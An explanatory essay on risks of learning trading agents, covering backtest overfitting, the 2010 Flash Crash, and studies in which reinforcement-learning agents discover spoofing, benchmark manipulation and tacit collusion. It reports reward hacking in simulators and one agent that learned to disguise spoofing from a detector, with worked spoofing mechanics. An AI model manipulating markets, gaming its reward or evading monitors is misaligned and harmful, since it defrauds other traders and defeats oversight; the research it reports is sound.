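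Suppose a share is worth $10 and trades at $9.50, and a fund is about to sell a large holding that will push the price down to $9. Val buys at $9.50, which supports the price. Flo sells short at $9.50, buys back at $9 and earns 50 cents a share. Meanwhile, its short sales help push the price further below the share's value.

Hall describes a market as a system for processing information, in which traders turn news and data into prices. The public has a stake in this because people base decisions on those prices and rely on the market when they need to buy or sell. They want prices that reflect the available information and a market that absorbs shocks, while each trader wants the highest return. These aims coincide when a trader profits by correcting wrong prices, as Val does, but Flo can also profit by making a price more wrong. At the extreme, Hall argues, Flo might learn that it earns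 most in unstable markets and trade in ways that amplify a shock. This incentive could stay hidden on ordinary days, so a long record in calm markets would offer little reassurance.

Flo could harm the public while making its owner rich. Val is more likely to disappoint its owner by behaving erratically or failing to adjust when the market changes. Managers could fine-tune Val by having people repeatedly choose the better of two proposed responses, but Hall warns that the managers would not know exactly what reward function they had given it.

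Val and Flo are hypothetical, and Hall said in 2024 that he saw none of these risks in the market at the time. In 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank still saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to the journalist Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. But much simpler agents can also meet a target without serving its purpose.

### Hidden tail risk

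An agent can score well on most measures of risk by taking a risk that rarely shows up in the data. Consider a strategy that gains 1% a month with probability 0.99 and loses everything with probability 0.01. Its expected return is slightly negative:

0.99 × 1% − 0.01 × 100% = −0.01% a month

The chance that a three-year backtest contains no loss is 0.99³⁶, or about 70%. For a ten-year backtest, it is still 30%. The table compares the strategy's true properties with its record in a three-year test without a loss.

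| Monthly figure | True value | In the test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average return | −0.01% | 1% |
| Standard deviation | 10% | 0% |
| Average of the worst 5% of months | −19.2% | 1% |

The standard deviation in the test is zero, so the Sharpe ratio is infinite. Even expected shortfall, in the last row, is a gain.

One real strategy of this type is selling insurance against a market crash, which brings in a steady premium until the crash comes. An agent can create the same pattern just by changing the size of its bets. Suppose it stakes $1,000 on a fair coin flip, doubles the stake after each loss, and stops at the first win or after seven losses in a row. It gains $1,000 with probability 127/128 and loses $127,000 otherwise, so its expected profit is zero. If it plays one round a month, it has about a 75% chance of making a profit every month for three years. Hall recalls that doubling up after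 a loss was standard wisdom among quantitative traders in the mid-1990s.

A learning agent can arrive at such a strategy without intending to deceive anyone. In calm data, such actions earn a reward nearly every time, so training reinforces them. A developer can add crashes to the simulator, but has to guess how often they happen. If the developer assumes a crash in one month out of 200 when the true rate is one in 100, the first strategy appears to earn 0.5% a month, and an agent that maximises expected profit will use it as much as it can.

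William Goetzmann, Jonathan Ingersoll, Matthew Spiegel and Ivo Welch studied the same problem among human fund managers in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007). They showed that managers without any forecasting skill can raise their Sharpe ratio by selling options. A manager can also take less risk after a lucky start, so that the good months count for more in the final ratio. Goetzmann and his co-authors proposed a different score:

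Θ = 1 / ((1 − ρ) × Δt) × ln(average of [(1 + r) / (1 + r_f)]^(1 − ρ))

Here r is the return in each period, r_f the risk-free return, Δt the length of a period in years, and ρ the strength of the risk penalty. With ρ at 3 and a risk-free return of zero, 36 monthly gains of 1% score 11.9% a year. If one of those months has a 30% loss instead, the average return is still positive but the score drops to −5.8%. A total loss gives a score of minus infinity.

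Managers with no special information cannot raise this score, on average across all possible outcomes, including disasters, by departing from the benchmark portfolio. But in a single record without a disaster, the score is as misleading as any other measure, so an owner also needs to examine the agent's holdings and consider what would happen to them in a crash.

### Lucky backtests

A developer who tries many strategies and keeps the one with the best backtest may simply be keeping the luckiest. Over four years, the measured annual Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The best result improves with the number of attempts:

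| Worthless strategies tried | Expected Sharpe ratio of the best one |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 |

The figures in the table are for independent strategies, and a hundred variations on one idea would give a smaller boost. But reinforcement learning is a search through a huge number of strategies. The agent may go through the same ten years of prices thousands of times, keeping the adjustments that raise its reward. The developer then compares the results of different network sizes and reward weights, so few developers could say how many strategies they had really tried.

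The usual defence is to train the agent on earlier years and test it on later ones. Xia and colleagues examined the testing methods of 80 systems and found such a split reported for 50 of them. The test also becomes less reliable if the developer looks at the score, changes the agent and tests it again on the same years, because those years have then become part of the training.

A test on past data can also include information that was not available at the time. Testing only on companies that exist today leaves out those that went bankrupt, which makes any strategy of buying shares after a steep fall look better than it is. Xia and colleagues found controls for this bias in 48 of the 80 systems. They also warn that a news story's time stamp may be earlier than when a trading system could have received it, and that companies revise some reports after publication. An agent tested on the final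 version trades on corrections that nobody had seen at the time.

Language models pose a further problem in backtests because their training data may describe the test period. An agent deciding whether to hold airline shares on 19 February 2020 may have been trained on accounts of the pandemic and the crash that followed. Its owner can tell it to ignore later events but can't easily check that it does. Removing names and dates helps, although a distinctive event may still reveal the period.

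The cleanest test uses prices from after the model's training cutoff, but this period is short for a new model. Over six months, the annualised Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so an excellent agent and a useless one could easily get the same score.

### Errors in the simulator

Hall mentions reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to collect reward without doing the intended task. An agent told to maximise its score in a computer game may circle endlessly, collecting bonus points. A trading simulator offers similar opportunities wherever it differs from the market. Suppose a company replaces each $100 share with two $50 shares, and the developer forgets to adjust the price history. The data then show an overnight fall of 50%. If the agent can see announcements of these splits, it will learn to short the shares beforehand, making profits that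 exist only in the simulator.

A more common error is to leave out price impact. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, describe a widely used rule for estimating it:

price move = daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

The table below assumes a share with a daily volatility of 2% and daily trading volume of $100 million, and an agent that correctly forecasts a 0.5% rise. For simplicity, the last column charges the whole price move to every share bought and ignores the cost of selling later.

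| Size of order | Profit without price impact | Profit with price impact |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $1 million | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| $4 million | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| $25 million | $125,000 | −$125,000 |

In a simulation that leaves out price impact, profit grows in proportion to the size of the order, so the agent learns to trade as much as it can. In a live market, it would lose money on the largest order even though its forecast was right. Aldridge and colleagues left price impact out of their tests, as did Sood and colleagues, so the results don't show how much money their agents could manage.

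Adding an impact formula reduces the problem if it suits the market. Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that common formulas greatly understate the effect of large orders in the most liquid markets. They measure time by trading activity rather than the clock, and estimate that it runs about 225 times faster in the US stock market as a whole than in less liquid individual shares. By this measure, selling 5% of a day's volume in stock-index futures is like selling 5% of a single share's daily volume on each of 225 consecutive days.

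### A market that changes after training

An agent with an accurate simulator and a sound backtest can still fail when the market's behavior changes. Hall compares this danger with what happened to Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund whose founders included Nobel prize winners. It thrived in the mid-1990s, when other funds and banks were hiring mathematicians to pursue similar trades. Financial crises in Asia in 1997 and Russia in 1998 brought it close to collapse, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. Hall notes that the data behind LTCM's value-at-risk calculations did not go back to turbulent periods such as 1987.

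A strategy's success can make it more fragile. Money flows to the best performers, and as more traders pursue the same opportunity, each earns less from it. Suppose a trade earns 2% and a fund holds five dollars of positions for every dollar of capital, for a return of about 10% before borrowing costs. If competition cuts the gain to 0.5%, the fund needs twenty dollars of positions per dollar of capital to earn the same 10%. A 5% loss on its positions would then wipe out all of its capital instead of a quarter of it. An agent told to maintain a target return would have a reason to borrow more as the trade's gains shrank, exposing its owner to larger losses.

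Retraining helps an agent keep up, but it can also make a neural network overwrite old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. An agent that keeps learning through several calm years might lose what it learned from an earlier crash. Hall thinks people still handle this trade-off between stability and adaptability better than current deep-learning systems do.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

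On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. In a report that October, the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, traced the crash to an automated selling program that did what its settings required. The program followed fixed rules and did not learn, so the case is evidence about badly chosen targets and only indirectly about learning agents.

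MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of the official report. A mutual-fund company, which journalists identified as Waddell & Reed, wanted to protect its shares against falling prices. It used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

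A volume target makes sense on most days, because a busy market can usually absorb more sales. On 6 May, the market was busy but could not absorb them. Investors were worried about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

| New York time | Events in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts to sell. High-frequency traders are among the likely first buyers and build up a position of about 3,300 contracts. |
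| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of these contracts and trade nearly 140,000 in total. The price falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts, many with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading for five seconds, after which the price stabilises and recovers. |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes, having sold into the recovery as well. |

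The program treated all this extra volume as a reason to sell faster. Suppose that other investors' business accounts for 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells leads to m trades, counting its own sale and any resales between fast traders. If the program always sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, its sales per minute settle at

S = 900 / (1 − 0.09 × m)

With no resales, m is 1 and the program sells 989 contracts a minute. It sells 1,957 a minute when m is 6 and 9,000 when m is 10. If m exceeds about 11, the number sold per minute keeps growing until the order is complete.

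The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many automated trading systems paused, as their owners had intended, when prices moved too far, and some market makers withdrew completely. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% different from those a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

The order also cost the seller an estimated $98.6 million to $229.8 million too much, roughly 2% to 6% of the order's value. Bart Zhou Yueshen, who studied the seller's trades with Albert Menkveld, gives this estimate in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*.

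How much of the crash the program caused is still in dispute. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, Waddell & Reed said that the market normally absorbed trades of this size easily. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, pointed out that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and that the program sold more than half of the order while prices were rising. During the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the program accounted for less than 5% of sales. CME had an interest in defending its own market, but the regulators' figures also show that the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. The 5% figure suggests that the program fell behind its 9% target as volume surged, so the feedback was probably weaker in the worst minutes than the formula above implies.

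The order was nevertheless large compared with what the fast traders could hold. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three preceding days. They found that the combined net position of all the short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the program was selling, and that high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous days. The official account drew on an early version of this research, so the two are not fully independent.

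The speed of the selling may explain why prices fell so far. Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula predicts that an order of this size will lower prices by 0.61%, but they fell by 5.12%. The program sold its contracts in about 20 minutes, while two earlier orders of similar size had taken five and six hours. If the temporary impact grows in proportion to the speed of selling, a sale fifteen times faster would lower prices by about 9%, more than enough to account for the crash. However, their model assumes that proportionality, and one crash can't confirm it.

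In 2015 the US government alleged that another trader, Navinder Sarao, had also contributed to the crash. It said that Sarao, a futures trader in London, had been spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that others misread supply or demand. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a draft study of the complete order book, concluded that his orders were "highly unlikely" to have caused it. They found that large imbalances between buy and sell orders far from the current price, where Sarao had placed his orders, had almost no effect on later prices. The data fitted the regulators' explanation that a large order had been badly executed in a stressed market. They also found that trade reports were increasingly delayed from around the start of the crash, which may have led some traders to withdraw.

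The evidence makes the program a likely trigger, in a market that was already fragile. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". In Hall's terms, the program was misspecified, because its owner cared about the price but gave it a target that left the price out. The same company had made one of the earlier, slower sales using both manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time. A minimum price would have stopped the program during the fall, but if prices had not recovered, the fund would have lacked the protection it wanted.

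## Can a trading agent learn to manipulate prices without being told to?

Navinder Sarao, the London trader in the Flash Crash case, was accused of spoofing deliberately. A learning agent could come to trade the same way without anyone planning it, because spoofing consists of ordinary actions. Market makers post large orders, cancel orders and sell shares all day. Some sequences of these actions mislead other traders, and an agent that maximises profit over many steps will learn such a sequence if it is profitable.

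### How ordinary orders add up to spoofing

Suppose an agent owns 100 shares. It can sell them at once for $10.00, or offer them at $10.01 and wait for a buyer. The wait may be long, because sellers currently offer more shares than buyers want. The agent first posts an order to buy 4,000 shares at $10.00, which changes the top of the order book:

| | Shares wanted at $10.00 | Shares offered at $10.01 | Imbalance |
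|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the large order | 500 | 1,500 | −0.5 |
| After the large order | 4,500 | 1,500 | 0.5 |

The imbalance is the shares wanted minus the shares offered, divided by the sum of the two. Many traders use it to forecast the price, so when buy orders far outweigh sell orders, they expect a rise and hurry to buy at $10.01. The agent lets its large order expire after a few seconds and offers its own 100 shares at $10.01, where they now sell faster.

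In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas measured how traders on the Nasdaq exchange responded to order book imbalances in April 2023. They called a book buy-heavy if the imbalance was above one third and sell-heavy if it was below minus one third. Market orders to buy Apple shares arrived almost nine times as often in a buy-heavy book as in a sell-heavy one. For Cisco, a new offer at the best price had a 6.7% chance of being filled within five seconds in a sell-heavy book and a 17.7% chance in a buy-heavy one. A new bid in a sell-heavy book had an 18.5% chance of being filled in that time.

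With these Cisco figures, the agent's plans can be scored over two five-second steps. The agent earns 50 cents, relative to the midpoint price, on every 100 shares it buys at $10.00 or sells at $10.01. The score also penalizes inventory, as Avellaneda and Stoikov's objective does. After each step the agent loses α × q², where q is its holding in lots of 100 shares. The book stays sell-heavy unless the agent tilts it, and at most 100 shares of the large order are assumed to fill.

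| Plan | Expected profit (cents) | Score if α is 5 cents | Score if α is 20 cents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Offer 100 shares in both steps, stopping after a sale | 6.5 | −2.5 | −29.5 |
| Bid for 100 shares, then offer 100 | 12.6 | −2.5 | −47.7 |
| Bid for 4,000 shares, then offer 100 | 18.1 | 3.8 | −39.3 |

With the lower penalty, the spoofing plan scores higher than only offering the shares. Q-learning can find this plan because the large bid leads to a buy-heavy book, where offers sell quickly, and this raises the bid's Q-value. The agent doesn't need an action called "spoof" or a concept of deception. With the higher penalty, the agent only offers its shares, because the large bid might fill and leave it holding more.

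### When manipulation is the best strategy

An early model included manipulation among the agent's built-in actions. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) represents a rising market as a small grid. Each square stands for a portfolio, and the trader moves towards a target by buying and selling two contracts. One blocked square stands for a contract that nobody will trade. The trader cannot get past it with honest orders but can move the block elsewhere with a spoofing order. The trader loses 1 point for each move and gains 1 for reaching the target.

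The researchers calculated the best actions in every square, and spoofing was among them in most squares. From one square, it reached the target in two moves instead of four. A fine that raised the cost of each manipulative action to 4.53 removed spoofing completely, but spoofing remained among the best actions in some squares even when a spoofing order had only a 10% chance of moving the block.

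The model shows that a profit-maximiser may use manipulation if it is available and cheap, but it doesn't show that an agent would discover it. The researchers chose a grid in which manipulation could help, and acknowledged that it might not be optimal in other grids. The fine worked partly because the trader paid it every time. If regulators caught one attempt in a hundred, the fine would have to be about a hundred times as large to deter a trader who cared only about average costs.

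Cartea and colleagues removed the ready-made action. Their agent is a market maker that can post a small or large order on either side, buy or sell one unit immediately, or do nothing. Its reward is the change in its wealth minus the inventory penalty. They worked out the best stationary strategy, meaning the best rule that depends only on the agent's current inventory and the state of the book. Because they solved for this strategy directly instead of training a particular algorithm, their result covers any algorithm that finds it.

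They count a sequence as spoofing if a large order on one side precedes an order on the other. For an agent that already owns shares, the best action changes in a fixed order as the inventory penalty rises:

small bid → large bid → large offer → small offer → immediate sale

The penalty levels at which the agent switches depend on the book. At some levels the best action is a large bid now and an offer once the book has become buy-heavy, which completes the spoofing sequence. Cartea and colleagues prove that such levels exist if two conditions hold:

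chance that a bid fills in a buy-heavy book < chance that an offer fills in a buy-heavy book

chance that an offer fills in a sell-heavy book < chance that a bid fills in a sell-heavy book

They also require that, as the order book goes from sell-heavy through neutral to buy-heavy, an offer becomes more likely to be filled and a bid less likely. They tested six stocks (Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla) with time steps of five seconds, one second and half a second, and the conditions held in every case.

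The conditions hold wherever traders react strongly enough to the imbalance. The theorem doesn't establish whether a real firm's penalty lies in the dangerous range, but the range seems to include plausible values. In simulations based on Amazon's data, an agent with a penalty of about a hundredth of the spread carried out roughly 25 spoofing sequences in 50 steps. A high enough penalty prevents spoofing. So does a spread close to zero, because the agent then loses almost nothing by trading immediately.

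Sometimes the agent does better if its large order fills. It buys at the lower price and then quickly sells at the higher one into a book that its own order has tilted. In the slides for *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2024), Cartea and colleagues call this manipulation for a round-trip trade. They use "spoofing" only for cases in which the agent is better off if the large order does not fill.

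Two such agents can also learn manipulation strategies that complement each other. In a simulation of trading in Cisco stock with half-second steps, both agents started with four units to sell and kept learning while they traded. One ended up never spoofing, while the other spoofed about 15 times in 50 steps, and both could sell into the order book tilted by the spoofing.

The main model's weakest assumption is that the large order always tilts the book and that no more than one unit of it can fill. Cartea and colleagues relaxed the first part. For most of the stocks, their conditions still hold if the order fails to tilt the book 20% to 50% of the time, depending on the stock. For Cisco and Intel, the conditions hold only up to failure rates of 4% to 20%. An agent has to at least double one side of a balanced book to tilt it, and these two stocks have long queues of orders. Doubling one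 side takes more than 2,000 shares for Cisco, compared with about 115 for Microsoft.

The limit on fills matters more. In the example above, an agent whose whole order filled would own 4,100 shares and pay a penalty of $84 after the first step alone. With α at 5 cents, spoofing beats honest selling by about 6 cents per attempt, so one complete fill in 2,000 attempts would cancel that advantage.

### An agent that discovered spoofing

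In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) used Q-learning to train an agent in a simulated market where large orders could fill completely. The market had 500 traders who bid at random around their own valuations, 500 who traded when the price departed from their valuations, and ten fast traders who predicted prices from the order book. The agent could buy immediately, post a bid just below the current price, cancel or refresh its bids, sell its shares, or do nothing. Its reward was the profit on each completed trade minus a small charge for every message to the exchange.

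A restricted version of the agent, which could not post or cancel bids, earned an average of $405 a day. The unrestricted agent earned $61,764 a day when its bids were for 2,500 shares and $120,997 when they were for 1,500. Byrd measured the agent's behaviour with a recogniser, a neural network that scores a sequence of actions from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing). The unrestricted agent scored 0.755 on average, close to the 0.842 scored by a program Byrd wrote to spoof.

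The ten fast traders together lost about $7 million a day. Less than 1% of that went to the spoofing agent, and most of the rest went to the thousand slower traders. An agent's profit can therefore be a poor measure of how much it disrupts a market.

Byrd's experiment is better evidence of discovery than the grid model, because the reward depended only on money and Byrd did not steer the agent towards spoofing. But Byrd had first confirmed, with hand-written programs, that spoofing was possible and profitable with the same actions. The experiment shows that a simple learner can discover spoofing in a market where it is easy to find. Discovering it among the millions of situations in a real order book could be much harder.

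### Training an agent not to spoof

A law against spoofing is hard to turn into a reward formula, since no single action breaks it. Byrd therefore trained the recogniser on examples. The hand-written spoofer and the honest traders produced 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions each, about 3% of them spoofing. The final recogniser made 37 mistakes on about 522,000 sequences held back for testing. For each action, it used only whether the trader was placing or cancelling an order and whether that order was to buy or to sell.

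Byrd then used the recogniser's score Θ in two ways. The first reduced the reward for a profitable trade:

new reward = reward × (1 − Θ)

With a score of 0.8, a gain of $1,000 counts as $200. The second method kept the rewards the same but changed how the agent chose its actions. Before each choice, the program added each possible action in turn to the agent's recent history, scored the result, and made the agent less likely to choose actions that looked like spoofing.

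| Agent | Average spoofing score | Agent's daily profit | Daily loss of a typical fast trader |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Restricted | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |
| Unrestricted, no guidance | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Reduced rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| Adjusted choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

Both methods cut the score by at least 90% and cost the agent about two thirds of its profit. The cost may be higher for a firm that can choose its order size, because the unguided agent earned almost twice as much with smaller bids. But guidance also eliminated some rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when the large bids filled by accident.

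It is less clear that the guided agents had stopped manipulating the market. They earned about 50 times as much as the restricted agent, and a typical fast trader lost nearly 50 times as much as it did when the restricted agent was trading. The guided agents may have found a legitimate use for waiting orders, or a kind of manipulation that the recogniser had never seen. The scores can't show which, because the same recogniser was used to guide the training and judge the result. Byrd acknowledges that guidance can only inhibit behaviour that the recogniser detects.

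Evasion is a realistic concern. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a paper on governing AI in finance, describes an earlier experiment in which a model learned to spoof and to disguise its orders as legitimate market making. A firm could test its agent better with a second recogniser, built separately and kept out of training. It could also withhold the actions that make spoofing possible, as Byrd did with the restricted agent. This is safer than a penalty but hardly practical for a market maker, who has to post and cancel orders.

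### Why spoofing pays less in a liquid market

The profits in these experiments depend on how easily a false signal moves the price. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues varied this by changing how closely a market maker's orders clustered around the share's value. They simulated nine levels of liquidity and averaged their results over 40,000 runs. Each market contained one spoofer, one market maker, 12 traders who ignored the order book and 12 who used it to judge which prices other traders would accept.

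The spoofer repeatedly posted a bid for 200 units just below the best bid, along with an offer to sell one unit. The researchers set the price of that offer by a simple rule, by searching for the best fixed price, or by training a reinforcement-learning agent to choose it. Spoofing made money in all nine markets, but much less in the liquid ones. In the least liquid market, the best fixed offer was 140 price steps above the estimated value of the share. In the most liquid market it was only 10, so the spoofer earned less per sale and had to sell more often.

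Gu and colleagues give two reasons. First, the market maker's offers near the true value show other traders that they can still buy cheaply, which counteracts the false impression of demand. Second, if the false signal does push up bids, the market maker's lower-priced offers sell before the spoofer's.

A spoofer that could update its orders about three times as often earned 34.5% more in the most liquid market and 12.6% more in the least liquid. A slower spoofer also ran a greater risk that its large bid would fill.

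These results fit Cartea and colleagues' finding that narrow spreads discourage manipulation, although neither study tested a live market. The protection could fail when it is most needed, since market makers may withdraw under stress, as some did in the Flash Crash. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether an agent would discover spoofing on its own, because the spoofing bid was built into all three strategies. Even the learning agent decided only how to profit from it.

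### Losing money on trades to move a benchmark

An agent can manipulate a price without placing orders that it will cancel. A financial benchmark is a published figure, such as the average price of a day's trades, used to calculate payments on other contracts. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, point out that the data behind benchmarks often come from parties with an incentive to manipulate those benchmarks.

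Suppose other traders exchange 15,000 shares at $10.00, which is what the shares are worth. An agent holds a contract that pays $1,000 for every cent by which the day's average price exceeds $10.00. It buys 5,000 shares at an average of $10.04, raising the day's average to $10.01. The agent has overpaid by $200 but collects $1,000 on the contract. The sellers gain $200, and whoever is on the other side of the contract loses $1,000.

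Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulated a market in which one trader had a stake in the benchmark and many others did not. They gave that trader either a simple manipulative strategy or one that a neural network learned through reinforcement learning. The manipulator earned less from trading, but its gain from the benchmark more than made up for this. The traders as a group also gained when benchmark payments were included. Without those payments, the total gains from trade were smaller than in the market without manipulation. The manipulation made the market less efficient and harmed outsiders with the opposite stake in the benchmark.

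The agent learned to accept worse trades to benefit its outside holdings. Gu and colleagues cite later work on the same problem to illustrate that such agents can find manipulative practices when profit is their only goal. Michael Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman examined the legal questions in *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?* (2021), since much of the law depends on what a trader intended.

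A recogniser like Byrd's would probably miss this strategy, because the agent's purchases are real and it doesn't need to cancel anything. The agent has an incentive to use the strategy because its reward adds the contract's value to the trading profit. A firm could remove that incentive by leaving the contract out of the reward, but it could bring the incentive back if it later chose among several agents by its own total profit.

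### Would this happen in a live market?

*The Agentic Regulator* concludes from the simulations that spoofing by trading agents, "inadvertent or otherwise, arises often". This overstates the evidence, because the researchers supplied the manipulative actions in several of the experiments and chose how the victims would behave in all of them.

The fast traders in Byrd's simulation lose hundreds of thousands of dollars a day and never change their strategy. A real firm would stop relying on the imbalance, or start checking how long large orders stay in the book. Cartea and colleagues used real responses, but mostly to imbalances that nobody in their study had created, some of which reflected actual demand. If an agent spoofed in every second step, as in their Amazon simulation, the imbalance would soon become a poor forecast and other traders would have less reason to follow it.

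Adaptation has not stopped people from spoofing, however. Cartea and colleagues cite Lee, Eom and Park (2013), who could identify individual traders on the Korea Exchange and found that spoofers earned substantial extra profits from the practice. Byrd notes that the CFTC filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020 alone. Spoofing evidently fools real traders often enough to be worthwhile, though the same trick might not keep working if repeated every ten seconds.

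A live agent would also have to notice the opportunity among random price changes. A 2026 study examined this difficulty for price manipulation more generally. Price impact can create such opportunities even without false orders. Under the square-root rule from the previous section, if an order for 100 shares moves the price by one cent, an order for 900 moves it by three. Suppose that nine purchases of 100 shares raise the price from $10.00 to $10.09, at an average cost of $10.05. A single sale of 900 shares then lowers the price only to $10.06, for a profit of $9. This works only if each price move lasts until the sale. An agent trained in a simulator that assumes this could therefore learn a manipulation that fails in the market.

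Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, compared reinforcement learning with a method that was given the correct form of the market model but had to estimate its parameters. Reinforcement learning did better when those estimates contained sampling errors, as any estimate from limited data will. At low volatility the other method did better, and at high volatility neither found the opportunities for manipulation. So high volatility may protect some markets, but a firm can't assume that its agent will miss an opportunity just because its analysts lack an exact model.

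Agents may also manipulate what other traders read. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) extends the simulations to agents that use a language model to influence market sentiment.

Cartea and colleagues call the spoofing in their model "unintentional" because the market maker never gave the algorithm an action that spoofs. But the agent selects the large bid because of the sales that follow, and those sales depend on other traders misreading the order book. "Unplanned by the owner" would be more accurate, though even that description becomes harder to defend if the firm sees the pattern in its records and leaves the agent running.

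There is no well-documented public case of a learning agent that discovered spoofing by itself in a live market. The known cases, including Sarao's, concern people accused of manipulating on purpose. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence of safety, because few financial firms say they let agents act with little human involvement, and outsiders would struggle to recognise a case. Public market data don't identify traders, so researchers usually can't link a cancelled bid to the sale that followed it. The link is even harder to find if an agent places the two orders on different exchanges. Even with complete order records, an investigator would need the agent's reward and training history to tell whether it had discovered the strategy or somebody had designed it.

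## Do trading agents learn to collude?

A spoofing agent profits by misleading other traders, but agents can also profit by competing less with each other. In tacit collusion, competitors keep their profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Shops can do this by keeping prices high, and traders who have the same private information can do it by placing smaller orders, so that the price reveals less of what they know.

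### Two traders with the same secret

Albert Kyle's model, in which an informed trader hides among noise traders, also works with several informed traders. Suppose two traders both learn that a share is worth $1 more than the market expects. The noise traders' net order is random, with a standard deviation of 1,000 shares, and the market maker raises the price by 47 cents for every 1,000 shares of net purchases.

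Hieu Tran and Hong Yu solve this case in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, holding the price impact fixed. For each unit of value, a trader orders 0.71 units in competition and 0.53 in a cartel, a group of competitors that maximises its joint profit. The table converts these figures into shares and dollars, and adds a case in which one trader deviates from the cartel.

| What the traders do | Orders | Average price rise | Average profit |
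|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both compete | 707 and 707 | 67 cents | $236 each |
| Both hold back, as a cartel | 530 and 530 | 50 cents | $265 each |
| One holds back, one cheats | 530 and 795 | 62.5 cents | $199 and $298 |

The cartel earns 12.5% more profit than the traders would by competing. But each trader can gain another $33 by cheating while the other holds back, so the cartel needs a way to deter cheating. If the other trader responds by competing in every later period, the cheater earns about $29 less per period from then on than it would have in the cartel. Tran and Yu calculate that this threat is enough when a trader values profit in the next period at least 53% as much as the same profit now.

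If the price impact is fixed, the market maker pays for the cartel's extra profit. If the market maker instead adjusts the impact to the traders' behaviour, each cartel member orders 500 shares and gains only about 6%, at the expense of the noise traders. Prices also become less informative, reflecting half of the variation in the share's value, compared with two thirds under competition.

### Q-learning traders that hold back

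In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) used Q-learning agents as the informed traders. Their market also contains "information-insensitive" investors, who ignore news and buy more when the price falls below its usual level. Pension funds that buy derivatives as a hedge are one example. The market maker tries to keep its inventory small and the price close to the asset's value, and learns how from the last 10,000 periods.

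In the basic version, two agents trade a new short-lived asset in each period. Both know its value and choose from 15 order sizes. They also see the previous asset's price and value, but never each other's orders. Each agent's reward is its own trading profit, and the next period's profit counts 95% as much as the current one's. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and stopped only when the agents' strategies had not changed for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

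They measured the result with an index:

Δ = (agents' profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A collusion index of 0 means competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. The agents' average index was above zero at every level of noise trading, and it was highest when noise was either very low or very high. In a typical low-noise market, the index was about 0.75 and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. Collusion made the market less liquid and prices less informative, and it widened the gap between price and value. These effects weakened as the number of informed agents grew.

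The source of the profits changed with the amount of noise. The table shows average profits per period, in simulation units, when many information-insensitive investors were present.

| Standard deviation of noise orders | Each agent | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | 54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | 54.5 | 16 | −125 |

### Little noise: punishing a rival who trades harder

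In the low-noise market, the agents learned to punish a rival for trading more aggressively. When Dou and colleagues forced one agent to do this for a single period, it earned more and its rival earned less. In the next period, both agents traded more aggressively and both lost profit.

The researchers also disturbed the price with unexpected noise orders. A disturbance equal to 0.25% of an agent's usual order produced no reaction on average. Disturbances of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% produced roughly the same burst of aggressive trading in the next period, followed by a weaker one. This is how a "price-trigger" strategy works. The traders hold back until the price crosses a threshold, and then compete for a while. When the researchers hid the previous price from the agents, the index fell to zero.

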